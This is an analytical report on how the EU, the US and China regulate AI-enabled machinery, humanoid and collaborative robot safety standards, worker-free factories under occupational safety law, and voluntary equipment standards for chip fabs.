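The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the part of the AI Act that places duties on "high-risk" AI, including rules on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. Under the original 2024 Act, those duties were to apply directly to some machines, in addition to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

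The change is meant to keep one safety system from having to go through two sets of rules. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body that studies occupational risks, gives the example of an anti-collision device. The device's maker might have had to assess it under the AI Act and then the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. The new arrangement should require only one assessment, but EUROGIP cautions that how well it works will depend on what the Commission writes. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports that members approved the wider package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

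Trade unions objected, and Ståhl and Romani (2026) set out the European Trade Union Confederation's case in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and never applies the emergency brake, leaving no record to show the driver what went wrong. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork, and that nobody knows how fully the Commission will carry its safeguards across. Makers may rely on AI Act standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard cannot create a protection missing from the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management.

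The forklift example somewhat overstates the gap. From January 2027 the Machinery Regulation will require self-evolving safety systems to record data on their safety decisions, and makers must ensure that the data are kept for a year. A notified body would also have to assess the braking system if it counts as self-evolving. But the records exist to prove compliance to authorities, so this rule would give the driver and the union's safety representative no right to them. Under the amended AI Act, the high-risk duties for AI in products do not start until August 2028, so the unions' main risk is a weak or late delegated act.

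The change makes little difference to who approves machines in the growth loop. The UK government examined it because the Machinery Regulation applies in Northern Ireland. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) explains that AI in machinery is high-risk only if the product is listed in Annex I and the AI has a safety role, rather than just automating work or improving performance. The department expects relatively few machines to meet both conditions at present, but more to do so as safety systems come to rely on AI.

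### Checks after sale

Under self-declaration, national authorities are responsible for finding dangerous machines once they are on the market. An authority that has good reason to suspect that a machine is dangerous must evaluate it and, if it breaks the rules, order the maker to correct it within a reasonable time. If the maker does not, the authority must have the machine withdrawn or recalled, or restrict its sale. Other EU countries then take similar steps unless one of them or the Commission objects within three months. Authorities can also act over a missing CE mark or an incomplete technical file, and against a machine that meets every requirement but is still dangerous.

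It is hard to tell how many self-declared machines would fail a check. Authorities tend to investigate products they already suspect, so the failure rate among those products would overstate the rate for machinery generally. Accident figures don't help much either. According to CECE, participants at the April 2026 meeting wanted to separate accidents caused by poor design or assessment from those caused by misuse, but noted that EU-level data are limited. The regulation required member states to supply information on accidents and safety defects by July 2025, and every five years after that.

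This evidence could eventually lead to tighter rules. The Commission can add a category to Part A if it poses a serious inherent risk and makers keep misapplying the standards, or if standards are missing, or if methods for assessing the risks of a new technology are still uncertain. Humanoid robots could plausibly meet the last condition. The Commission would have to consult national experts, and Parliament or the member states' governments could block the decision within two months, or four if either asked for more time. A run of serious accidents could therefore lead the Commission to end self-declaration for a whole class of robots without a new law.

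### The United States and China

No US agency approves industrial machinery before sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers, who must guard dangerous machines in their workplaces. The main qualification is that OSHA's rules generally require electrical equipment to have a listing from a recognised test laboratory or another accepted form of approval. Equipment made for a particular customer can qualify on its maker's own test data. The electrical parts of a mass-produced robot may therefore need testing by an outside laboratory in the US, even when the same robot would need no outside testing in the EU.

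China's compulsory certification scheme has concentrated on consumer and electrical goods, and certification of industrial robots has been voluntary. But firms need a licence to manufacture what Chinese law calls special equipment, which includes cranes, pressure vessels and forklift trucks. A Chinese factory could therefore design and install its own robots more freely than it could build its own cranes.

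## Safety standards for collaborative, mobile and humanoid robots

Fixed robot arms have had published safety standards for decades. The main safety standard for walking humanoids is still a draft, and factories that use humanoids have mostly kept them behind barriers. The lack of a final standard doesn't make humanoids illegal to sell or use, but it makes them harder to sell for work beside people.

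| Standard | What it covers | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | Industrial arms and the cells around them | Revised 2011 and 2025 |
| ISO/TS 15066 | Contact between arms and people | 2016, now part of ISO 10218-2 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | 2020, revised 2023 |
| R15.08, Parts 1 to 3 (US) | Factory robots that plan their own routes | 2020, 2023 and 2026 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots outside industry | 2014, revision put to a vote in 2024 |
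| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance actively | Committee draft in 2026 |

### Robot arms and the limits on contact

Part 1 of ISO 10218, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is for firms that make robot arms. It requires an emergency stop, for example, and limits the arm to 250 millimetres per second while someone stands close by to program it. Part 2 is for integrators and covers the whole cell, including its fences and gates. The 2025 revision, the first in 14 years, states more explicitly how reliable each safety function must be.

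Collaborative robots are arms meant to share a space with people. The Danish firm Universal Robots sold its first in 2008, but ISO did not publish numerical limits on contact until 2016, in ISO/TS 15066. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 moved this material into Part 2 and replaced the term "cobot" with "collaborative applications", according to the website Humanoid Liability. The new term makes sense because the same arm can be harmless with a padded gripper and dangerous with a blade.

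The specification limits both force and pressure for each region of the body, and a simple model of a collision turns those limits into a maximum speed. Take an arm whose moving parts weigh 20 kg and which carries a 5 kg load. The model counts half the moving parts plus the load, or 15 kg. It treats a person's chest as a 40 kg mass behind a spring with a stiffness k of 25,000 newtons per metre. The two masses act together as an effective mass μ:

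μ = 1 / (1/40 + 1/15) = 10.9 kg

The chest limit is 140 newtons if the arm traps someone and 280 newtons for a brief blow from which the person can recoil. If the spring absorbs all the energy of the impact, then ½μv² = F²/2k, and the highest permitted speed is

v = F / √(μk) = 280 / √(10.9 × 25,000) = 0.54 metres per second

The pressure limit can be stricter than the force limit. For a brief blow to the breastbone, it is 240 newtons per square centimetre, so a gripper corner that touches half a square centimetre may exert at most 120 newtons. That reduces the maximum speed to 0.23 metres per second.

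Now suppose each cycle includes 3 metres of movement and 2 seconds of gripping and releasing. Ignoring acceleration, the arm's hourly output would be:

| Arrangement | Speed | Time per part | Parts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a fence | 1.5 m/s | 4.0 s | 900 |
| Near people, rounded gripper | 0.54 m/s | 7.6 s | 470 |
| Near people, sharp corner | 0.23 m/s | 15 s | 240 |

Working near people would therefore cut the arm's output by about half, even with a well-designed gripper, and slow any machine the arm feeds. A real design must also pass the same check for every other body part the arm could hit. An integrator can avoid most of the loss with sensors that let the arm run at full speed when nobody is near and slow or stop it as someone approaches.

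### Mobile robots

ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks that carry goods around factories and warehouses. They must detect people in their path and stop before hitting them. The American standard R15.08 covers more independent machines, including robots that plan their own routes and can find a new one when something blocks the way, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *New U.S. Standard Sets the Bar for Industrial Mobile Robot Safety*.

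R15.08 took far longer than its drafters expected. In November 2017 they had a nearly complete draft of Part 1 and planned to publish it with Part 2 in early 2019, according to *Robot Safety Standards Development for Mobile Robots* from A3, the North American automation trade association. Part 1 is dated 2020 and took about four years, according to Manufacturing AUTOMATION's *RIA publishes new ANSI safety standard for industrial mobile robots* (2021). Part 2, for integrators, was published in July 2023, more than four years late. Part 3, which ANSI's *Industrial Mobile Robots* (2026) describes as guidance for users, followed in 2026.

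The international counterpart, ISO 26058-1, has taken even longer. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint ISO study group has worked on mobile robots since 2021 and identified the need for a new standard. ISO still listed that standard as a working draft in June 2026.

### Why switching off is not enough

Most machine safety relies on the machine becoming harmless when it loses power. If someone opens the gate of a robot cell, the arm stops and its brakes hold it in place. Engineers call an immediate power cut a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the motors first bring the machine to rest and then lose power.

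A two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report for the engineering association IEEE, gives current humanoids an average height of 163 cm and weight of 66 kg. If such a robot topples, its centre of mass falls by about 80 cm and releases about 500 joules. That is more than 300 times the roughly 1.6 joules permitted for the brief chest contact in the worked example, although only part of the energy would reach a person underneath. Walking more slowly would hardly reduce this energy, since nearly all of it comes from the robot's height.

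Agility Robotics, the US maker of the humanoid Digit, had this problem with an early safety system. The company's *Built for the Real World* explains that Digit first got a remote emergency stop and then a safety controller outside the robot. If communication with the controller failed, Digit fell over. The engineers then put a separate safety computer inside the robot, which can step in if the main software makes a bad decision, and gave Digit a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors now keep power until the robot has come to rest without falling.

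A controlled stop would not help if a leg motor seized or the battery failed suddenly, because the robot could no longer control its legs. People therefore also need to stay far enough away that the robot cannot hit them if it falls. For the average humanoid, that means at least 1.6 metres, and more if it is carrying something in outstretched arms.

The robot must also react before a person enters that area. Safety engineers commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second, so if a humanoid needs two seconds to detect someone and sit down, that person could come 3.2 metres closer. Adding the reach of a fall gives a separation of almost 5 metres, even if the robot starts out standing still, so a robot in a busy warehouse aisle might have to spend much of its day sitting down.

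### Digit 5 and the evidence so far

In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot meant to work near people without barriers. It uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, and stops or sits if it needs to avoid a collision, according to *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Bloomberg report. Lights and sounds warn people before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes around a corner.

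Agility uses "cooperative safety" to mean that a robot shares a space with people but keeps a safe distance from them. This is a more modest goal than that of a collaborative arm, which is allowed to touch people. An Agility representative explains in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that the robot has to tell a person from a stone pillar and then shut down any part that could cause harm. The interview, given before the launch, describes the problem as already solved.

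The public evidence is not strong enough to confirm that. Digit robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, but they did so behind barriers, so those hours are weak evidence of how reliably Digit 5 detects people. Even 65,000 hours without barriers or injuries would show, with 95% confidence, only that injuries happen less than about once in 22,000 hours. That is about 11 years of full-time work for one person, but a factory with a thousand robots would log that many hours in a day.

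Other people in the industry are more cautious. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to work outside safety cages within 18 months but considers the standards far from ready. He cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless-car firms in recording failures and learning from them. iMerit has a commercial interest in that argument, but it is reasonable to doubt that a polished demonstration reveals much about rare failures. Cass's hardest cases are homes with children, pets and clutter, and a factory can remove most of those hazards.

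### The draft for robots that balance

ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover industrial robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or self-balancing wheels. MTA, a British manufacturing trade association, circulated the proposal for comment until April 2025. According to the proposal, ISO 3691-4 excludes these machines, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not apply to industrial sites.

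ISO listed *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* in June 2026 as a committee draft under consultation. Once the committee agrees, at least 75% of the national bodies that vote must approve a draft international standard, and a final draft then needs the same majority, according to ISO's August bulletin (2026). National bodies had until late September or October to vote on drafts that ISO circulated in July, so the first vote alone takes about three months. The standard will therefore not be published by the end of 2026.

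The humanoid standard may not be ready until mid-2028. Novanta, which takes part in the drafting, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. Humanoid Liability estimates 2027, but R15.08 is a reason to doubt that date.

Part 1 also does not cover the hazards of extreme climates, explosive atmospheres or loads such as molten metal and acid. A self-expanding economy would have to produce a lot of metal and chemicals, so some of its robots would have to rely on other standards or on the maker's own risk assessment. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction a human operator fully controls. ISO plans to develop a separate second part, for integrators, that will cover complete applications.

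Novanta wants the standard to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them, which would leave room for better balance software and new leg designs. But Prather and Keller argue that manufacturers need clear criteria for proving that a robot is safe, and they consider stability tests the most urgent need. A standard that requires a robot to "stop safely" without defining a test for it would leave manufacturers and customers almost as uncertain as before.

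### What a maker can do without a standard

Without a harmonised standard, a European maker can still self-declare any humanoid that does not need a notified body, but it loses the presumption of conformity and must justify its own solution. It could borrow tests from ISO 10218 for the arms and from ISO 3691-4 for detecting people, but would have to design its own tests for falls. This adds engineering work and legal risk but requires no outside approval.

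The missing standard could cause more trouble for safety components. A notified body must assess a new type of sensor for detecting people if no harmonised standard or common specification covers it. Self-evolving detection systems would need that assessment even if ISO 25785-1 were finished.

Agility's Digit 5 uses AI to detect people, and the company plans to expand in Europe from early 2027, so the robot may become an early test case for whether frozen neural networks count as self-evolving.

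After ISO publishes the text, European standards bodies must still adopt it and the Commission must cite it before it creates a presumption of conformity. ISS (2026), the Serbian standards institute, already links the planned European version to the Machinery Regulation, and DIN's *Robotics* shows that work on the German edition began in March 2026. This early work should shorten the wait after ISO publishes.

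American makers have no equivalent presumption, but a robot's electrical equipment may still need a test laboratory's approval. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* reports that Digit passed a federally recognised laboratory's field inspection at a customer's site in November 2025, before any standard for balancing robots existed.

Customers can demand more than the law requires. Prather and Keller expect deployment to remain slow and limited to tightly controlled places until makers and buyers have shared standards. Agility had about $300 million in multiyear orders by September 2026, so some customers are willing to commit without such standards. But its 2025 revenue was only about $1.8 million. Prather and Keller also say the return on investment remains unclear, so the lack of standards may not be the main reason for slow adoption.

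### Keeping robots and people apart

Barriers let factories use humanoids before anyone has agreed how to make them safe near people. At a Schaeffler car-parts plant, the humanoid Digit has worked behind a plexiglass wall, carrying 25-pound baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor. If it falls, it may damage itself or the basket, but nobody is close enough to be hit.

Enclosing each robot separately becomes impractical as the number of robots grows. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg that a warehouse cannot surround each of 150 robots with 10-by-20 plexiglass walls. If those dimensions are in feet, the enclosures would take up about 2,800 square metres, excluding aisles. They would also stop the robots from moving where they were needed, which is much of the reason for giving them legs.

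Diez's objection applies to buildings where people and robots work side by side. A factory designed for robots could put a single barrier around the production area and let 150 humanoids move freely inside it. People would enter only after the robots had stopped in a stable position. The design would still have to protect maintenance workers, but each robot would not need to recognise a person in a crowded aisle. If no people ever entered the workplace, the main consequence of a fall would be the cost of repairs.

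Using wheels instead of legs can also avoid the gap. Bloomberg's report describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels. A robot with arms on a wide, heavy base stays upright when its power fails, so the draft for balancing robots doesn't cover it and the existing mobile-robot standards fit it better. It would struggle with stairs, but a new factory can be built with flat floors.

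### How long standards take

In October 2026 the European Commission proposed a law to speed up standard-setting. It estimated that the law would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The six-year average is only a rough guide to robots, because it covers standards for many products and the Commission was arguing for reform. Still, R15.08 Part 1 took four years, and ISO/TS 15066 came eight years after the first collaborative arm, which suggests that six years is realistic.

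If output doubled every 14 months, as in Binder's estimate that includes construction lags and resource depletion, it would grow about 11-fold in four years and 35-fold in six. Most robots in such an economy would then have been designed after drafting of any given standard began. A standard that specified particular sensors or leg mechanisms could be out of date by the time it was published, which supports Novanta's preference for defining outcomes. The formula for collision speed has lasted better because it depends on the human body rather than on a particular robot.

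*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and handling falls. Fewer dealt with standards, which had fallen behind the technology.

China is trying to write standards for humanoid robots while it deploys them. Its industry ministry proposed at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), and is also seeking the capacity to deploy 10,000 humanoids. In October the market regulator approved six national standards, including one on how humanoids perceive their surroundings, as Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports. Chinese experts also led work on the first international standard for legged robots.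 But the tests that 吴 (2026) describes in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* measure how well a robot handles stairs, slopes and obstacles and completes its tasks, so a robot could do well on them and still fall on someone when its power fails.

The European proposal would let makers use interim documents to support their declarations while the full standard is being prepared. For humanoids, an agreed fall test and a method for calculating safe distances would be useful long before a complete standard is ready. The proposal would also make common specifications a clearer fallback when standards are late. But the European Parliament and the member states' governments must still examine it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), so it may come too late to speed up ISO 25785-1.

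## Factories without workers and occupational safety law

A factory that keeps people off its production floor avoids the hardest problem with humanoid robots, which is proving that they are safe near people. It also avoids much of workplace safety law, most of which applies only where an employee could get hurt. Even in a staffed factory, US and EU workplace rules rarely require outside approval before a machine starts running. Instead, inspectors check later and can impose fines. Rules that protect neighbours and firefighters still apply after the workers leave, and some require a firm to wait for an authority's approval.

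### What an employer owes its employees

The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gives each employer two main duties, set out in the U.S. Code's *Duties of employers and employees* (2018). The employer must comply with OSHA's detailed standards. Under the "general duty clause", it must also keep its employees' workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA uses this clause for serious hazards that no detailed standard covers, according to the University of Utah's *General Duty Clause*. The Act defines an employer as a business that has employees, so a firm that employed nobody would owe neither duty.

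OSHA has no standard specifically for robots and relies mostly on its general rules for machines. In 2005, it answered questions about how its guarding rule applied to robotic laundry shuttles. That rule, in the eCFR's *General requirements for all machines*, protects "the operator and other employees in the machine area" from moving parts, flying chips and sparks. A machine needs a guard at the point where it does its work only if its operation "exposes an employee to injury". A milling machine that only a robot loads, on a floor that nobody can enter while it runs, exposes no one and so doesn't need that guard.

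A few clauses of the rule don't mention employees. They require firms to anchor fixed machines, enclose revolving drums, and guard fan blades less than seven feet above the floor. But to defend a citation, OSHA must show that an employee could have reached the hazard, so these clauses also have little effect in a factory without workers.

Maintenance is more dangerous because people reach inside the machines. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* requires workers to shut a machine down, disconnect it from every energy source and lock the switch or valve. They must then release any stored energy, such as compressed air, and check that the machine is de-energized. The employer must write the procedures, inspect them every year and train the workers.

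The lockout rule covers servicing that could injure employees, so a robot that replaces another robot's motor does not need a padlock. However, since 1990 the rule has required isolating switches on newly installed machines to be built to accept a lock, which costs little and needs no outside approval.

EU law has a similar structure. The 1989 Framework Directive makes employers responsible for workers' safety in every aspect of their work, and a 2009 directive covers the machines that workers use. If a machine's safety depends on how it is installed, a competent person must inspect it before first use. National law defines who is competent, and the firm can often use one of its own employees. The Machinery Regulation covers the product, so it applies even if the factory has no workers, though the maker then has fewer people to consider in the risk assessment.

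Workplace equipment generally doesn't need prior approval, but there are some exceptions. Germany requires an approved inspection body to check certain pressure equipment before first use, and many US states inspect boilers. Since 1988, OSHA has also allowed presses that start automatically once a sensor shows that the operator's hands are clear, but only if an outside body first validates the safety system. OSHA found in a 2004 review that no plant had used this option, because no organisation had offered to do the validation. The rule doesn't affect a press that a robot feeds, but it shows how requiring approval can block a technology if nobody is willing to give it.

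### Inspections and fines

OSHA inspects few workplaces each year. The AFL-CIO, a federation of US trade unions, calculates that federal inspectors could visit each workplace once every 191 years, compared with once every 84 years in 1991, according to EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. This average overstates the time between inspections for a dangerous factory, because OSHA concentrates on hazardous industries and responds to complaints and serious injuries. A factory with few workers would produce fewer complaints and serious injuries.

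Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026) reports that the number of inspectors fell from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025, according to the Labor Department's inspector general. The AFL-CIO gives a lower figure of 618 for federal inspectors. The administration proposed 24,929 inspections for fiscal 2026, according to Stone Update's *Slower Pace Seen in OSHA Inspections*. Inspectors found 42% fewer wilful violations, which carry some of the highest penalties, between April and September 2025 than in the same months of 2024.

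Most fines are small for a manufacturer. EHS Today reports an average federal penalty of $4,678 for a serious violation in fiscal 2025 and a median of $16,550 when a worker died. That median equals the maximum penalty for a single serious violation. OSHA did not raise its penalties for inflation in 2026, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Hawaii OSHA Keeps Penalty Levels Unchanged for 2026* (2026).

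Repeated or severe safety failures cost employers more. Fuyao Glass America's Ohio plant agreed in December 2026 to pay $399,999, hire more safety staff and accept outside audits after a worker's amputation (*Fuyao Agrees to Safety Overhaul After Worker Amputation*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2026). In the same week, OSHA proposed penalties of $342,265 against ACC Foods because inspectors had found continuing machine hazards (*Food Manufacturer Faces Penalties Over Uncorrected Machine Hazards*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2026). Fuyao's payment would buy about 13 of the $30,000 robots in Binder's calculation.

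In 2016 Regina Elsea entered a robot cell at Ajin USA, an Alabama car-parts maker, to clear a fault. The robot restarted and killed her. After her death, OSHA proposed about $2.5 million in penalties against Ajin and two staffing agencies, largely over lockout and guarding. Inspectors applied the ordinary machine rules.

Some recent changes favour employers with few workers. In July 2025, OSHA extended its 70% penalty reduction for small employers to firms with up to 25 employees. A rider on OSHA's budget also bars routine safety inspections of firms with ten or fewer employees in industries with low injury rates. The inspector general flagged nearly 500 inspections that the rider may have barred, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026). OSHA counts all of a firm's employees, so a large manufacturer would not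 qualify just because one of its plants had almost no workers. A new company that ran its factories with AI and robots might qualify.

Other proposed changes matter less to an automated plant. *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, describes a plan, aimed at work such as sport and entertainment, to limit the general duty clause for some inherently risky professions. *Regulatory Updates in 2027* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) lists changes for safety managers to watch that year, including new standards for first aid and head protection and a possible heat rule, but robots need none of these protections.

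### How close existing factories come

Engineers call a factory "lights-out" or "dark" if it can run with nobody inside. FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and machine-tool controls, has the best-known example. Machine Design's *Barely There* reports an estimate that robots there build 50 robots every 24 hours and can run untended for up to 30 days.

FANUC describes its factories as only partly unmanned. In *Introduction of Factories*, the company says that its machining shops can run unmanned for long hours, including nights and weekends, but that workers and collaborative robots assemble heavy parts together in other buildings. GE's *More Robots More Jobs* reports on a visit to FANUC, which had more than 2,700 robots across 20 factories. A crowd there stopped to stare at the one worker they saw tending a long row of machines.

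FANUC's plant for motor parts comes closer to full automation. The company's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes a process that is automatic from the supply of materials to shipping, and machines change the jaws that grip parts on the lathes. Yet when FANUC moved this work into a new building in 2024, it improved the ventilation to make the air safe for people. Another Japanese machine-tool plant could run for up to 72 hours without people, according to Seisanzai Japan's *Next-generation smart factory with 30% increase in MC production capacity* (2019).

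Chinese factories in other industries have also automated much of their work. Xinhua reported in September 2026 that a machine-tool maker in Shenyang had converted three workshops to run around the clock with almost no people. Previously, each worker looked after one or two machines and loaded them by hand. A manager there says productivity rose by 50%. The factory also uses AI to detect people smoking, so some staff evidently still go in. At an ore-processing plant owned by the steelmaker Ansteel, staff run the whole process from a control room two kilometres away.

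Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing has 11 production lines in 81,000 square metres and can make more than 10 million phones a year, according to *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Duc, 2026). People still load components and move finished phones to the packaging machines. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* says that 81% of the whole line is automated and that people are also needed for supervision and maintenance. One phone every six seconds would come to only about 5 million a year, which is hard to reconcile with the stated capacity of more than 10 million.

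Claims that car plants run without workers also need care. Zeekr has more than 800 robots in its welding shop, and a company vice-president describes "almost complete lights-out production" in CleanTechnica's *Dark Factories* (2025), but only for welding. Chang'an's factory in Chongqing has over 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles and finishes a car every minute, but *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) says it can only "theoretically" run without human labour.

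Companies publish robot counts more readily than the number of people left on each shift. Machining can run for days with nobody present, but assembly, loading and repairs still need people. A plant that people visit only for maintenance is therefore a realistic next step, while one that nobody ever enters is further off.

### From 200 workers a shift to a weekly crew

Suppose a US plant makes machine parts around the clock with 200 workers on every shift, for a total of 33,600 worker-hours a week. The owner then automates production and handling, leaving only a maintenance crew of six who visit for ten hours a week. Worker-hours fall 560-fold, to 60. Even if each hour of maintenance were ten times as dangerous as an hour of the old work, injuries would fall 56-fold.

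| Duty | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Training forklift drivers | Vanishes if the trucks drive themselves |
| Guards on each machine | Shrinks to a fence and the places the crew can reach while machines run |
| Noise, air quality and first aid | Shrinks to the hours of each visit |
| Chemical training | Shrinks to six people |
| Lockout | Stays for every repair by a person |
| Fire protection and building permits | Stay |
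| Pollution and chemical-accident rules | Stay |

The lockout duty would still apply if a contractor did the maintenance. The contractor would be the crew's employer, and the two firms would have to tell each other about their lockout procedures. Staff who run the plant from a distant control room are also employees, though they mainly face office hazards.

Lockout would be harder than in an ordinary factory. A gate that pauses the robots when it opens is not enough for repairs, because the lockout rule does not accept push buttons and other control circuits as a way to isolate energy. Locking the main circuit breaker would not disable a mobile robot with its own battery, so the crew would have to isolate each robot's battery or keep the robots out of the work area with a solid barrier.

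The main burden would be production lost to lockout. If the whole plant stopped for each ten-hour visit, it would lose about 6% of its output. If every plant in the growth loop did the same, growth would fall from 0.8 to about 0.75 a year. An owner could divide the floor into ten fenced zones and stop each for one hour, which would reduce the loss to 0.6%. If robots did all the repairs, the loss from lockout would disappear.

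### What protects people outside

Some industrial plants have long run without permanent staff, though an explosion at one can still harm people nearby. *Working Without Workers* describes an operator who watched several Air Products gas plants from home, tried to restart a failed process over a telephone line, and drove to the site only if that didn't work.

OSHA's process-safety rule, which covers large amounts of dangerous chemicals, partly supports the idea that regulation stops applying once the workers are gone. It exempts sites that employees visit only periodically, provided the sites are far from all other buildings, processes and people. An unstaffed factory on an industrial estate would therefore not qualify.

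Other rules apply even to the remote site. The Environmental Protection Agency's accident-prevention rules cover any plant with more than 10,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia, a common refrigerant, whether or not anyone works there. The owner must analyse the worst possible release and file a plan, though the duties are lighter if the release could not reach the public. The agency does not have to approve the plan before the plant starts. EHS Today reports that the administration has proposed abolishing the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates explosions and leaks. That would mean fewer lessons from accidents but would not change any permit.

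Firefighters could lose some protection at factories without workers. US firms must give fire departments an annual list of hazardous chemicals, but only if OSHA's rules require them to keep safety data sheets for those chemicals. That duty would still apply if a crew visited every week, but it might not if no employee ever entered the site. Even then, the owner would have to notify emergency planners about large amounts of the most dangerous substances.

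Most US jurisdictions base their building codes on the International Building Code, under which nobody may use or occupy a new building until a local official issues a certificate of occupancy. The code normally requires exits for one person per 100 square feet of industrial space, so a factory as large as Xiaomi's would need exits for about 8,700 people unless the official accepted a lower number. Most large factories would still need sprinklers and access for firefighters.

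In the EU, a firm that plans to hold very large amounts of dangerous substances must send the authorities a safety report before it starts operating. The authorities must give the firm their conclusions within a "reasonable period" and can forbid it to start if its precautions are seriously deficient. As with other site permits, each new plant needs its own review, even if it has no workers.

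## Chip fabs: voluntary equipment standards and tool qualification

No public authority checks whether the machines in a chip factory, or fab, make good chips. Fabs build chips in layers on silicon discs called wafers. A lithography tool projects a pattern onto each layer, and an etch tool removes material to match the pattern. If either works badly, the chips fail and the owner loses money, so chipmakers test the tools themselves. These tests can take longer than many government approvals, but a firm that makes chips for its own robots can decide how much testing it needs. Governments restrict which countries may buy the most advanced lithography tools, but these export controls don't check how well the tools work.

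### Safety guidelines that buyers enforce

The main safety document for fab tools is SEMI S2, a guideline first published in 1991. Its publisher, the industry association SEMI, describes the use of its standards as "entirely voluntary" and does not certify tools against them. Chipmakers make the standards binding by writing them into contracts. According to SEMI's *50 Years of Standards*, an average purchase order for fab equipment may refer to them more than 20 times. International chipmakers also require suppliers to provide certificates of conformity from outside evaluators, according to SEMI's Chinese site.

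S2 covers the whole tool, including its moving parts, chemicals, wiring and software. SEMI publishes companion guidelines on exhaust (S6), evaluator qualifications (S7), ergonomics (S8), risk assessment (S10), fire (S14) and electrical design (S22).

To assess a supplier's etch tool that uses a toxic gas, an evaluator studies the drawings, chemical list and safety interlocks, then tests the machine. In one test, the evaluator releases a tracer gas inside an enclosure and measures whether any leaks out. The emergency button must stop the moving parts and cut off the toxic gas, but the exhaust must keep running because some gas may remain inside. The evaluator also considers what would happen if a single part failed.

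Intertek, a test laboratory that sells these evaluations, says the resulting report is the key to a buyer's acceptance of the tool. *Enhancing the Long-term Safety, Reliability, and Maintainability of Advanced Semiconductor Equipment*, by Intertek engineer Browne (2026), lists incomplete or inconsistent documents among the most common causes of delay. AI could probably remove most of the delay these documents cause.

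SEMI revises S2 slowly. The July 2024 version took three years, and Nguyen (2024) expects the next in July 2027 (*New Version of SEMI S2-0724 Published*). The slow pace matters less than the wait for a humanoid standard, because S2 sets safety goals instead of prescribing designs. A supplier can use technology that S2 does not mention if that technology performs at least as well.

### Where the law still applies

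In Europe, a fab tool is machinery, so its maker normally signs its own declaration and affixes the CE mark, as it would for a lathe. The tool's software also brings duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Since September 2026, the act has required makers of digital products to give early warning of actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents within 24 hours, as SEMI explains. Those reports come after sale and don't delay a new tool. Taiwan has a certification scheme for fab equipment, but the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *SEMI E187 Cybersecurity Specification for Fab Equipment Certification Scheme* (2026) covers cybersecurity, not how well a tool makes chips.

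In the United States, a fab building faces stricter controls than most of the tools inside it. Fabs use silane, which can ignite on contact with air, and arsine, which can kill at very low concentrations. The model building and fire codes therefore put fabs in their own hazard class, limit the quantity of chemicals, and set rules for gas detection, exhaust and sprinklers. Besides the standard certificate of occupancy, each new fab usually needs a fire official's permit for its chemicals.

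A local electrical inspector may also refuse to let a firm connect a tool that no recognised laboratory has examined. A laboratory can evaluate an unlisted tool on site, but unlike a listing, this approval covers only that machine. New process chemicals may need government approval even when the tool that uses them does not.

### From delivery to production

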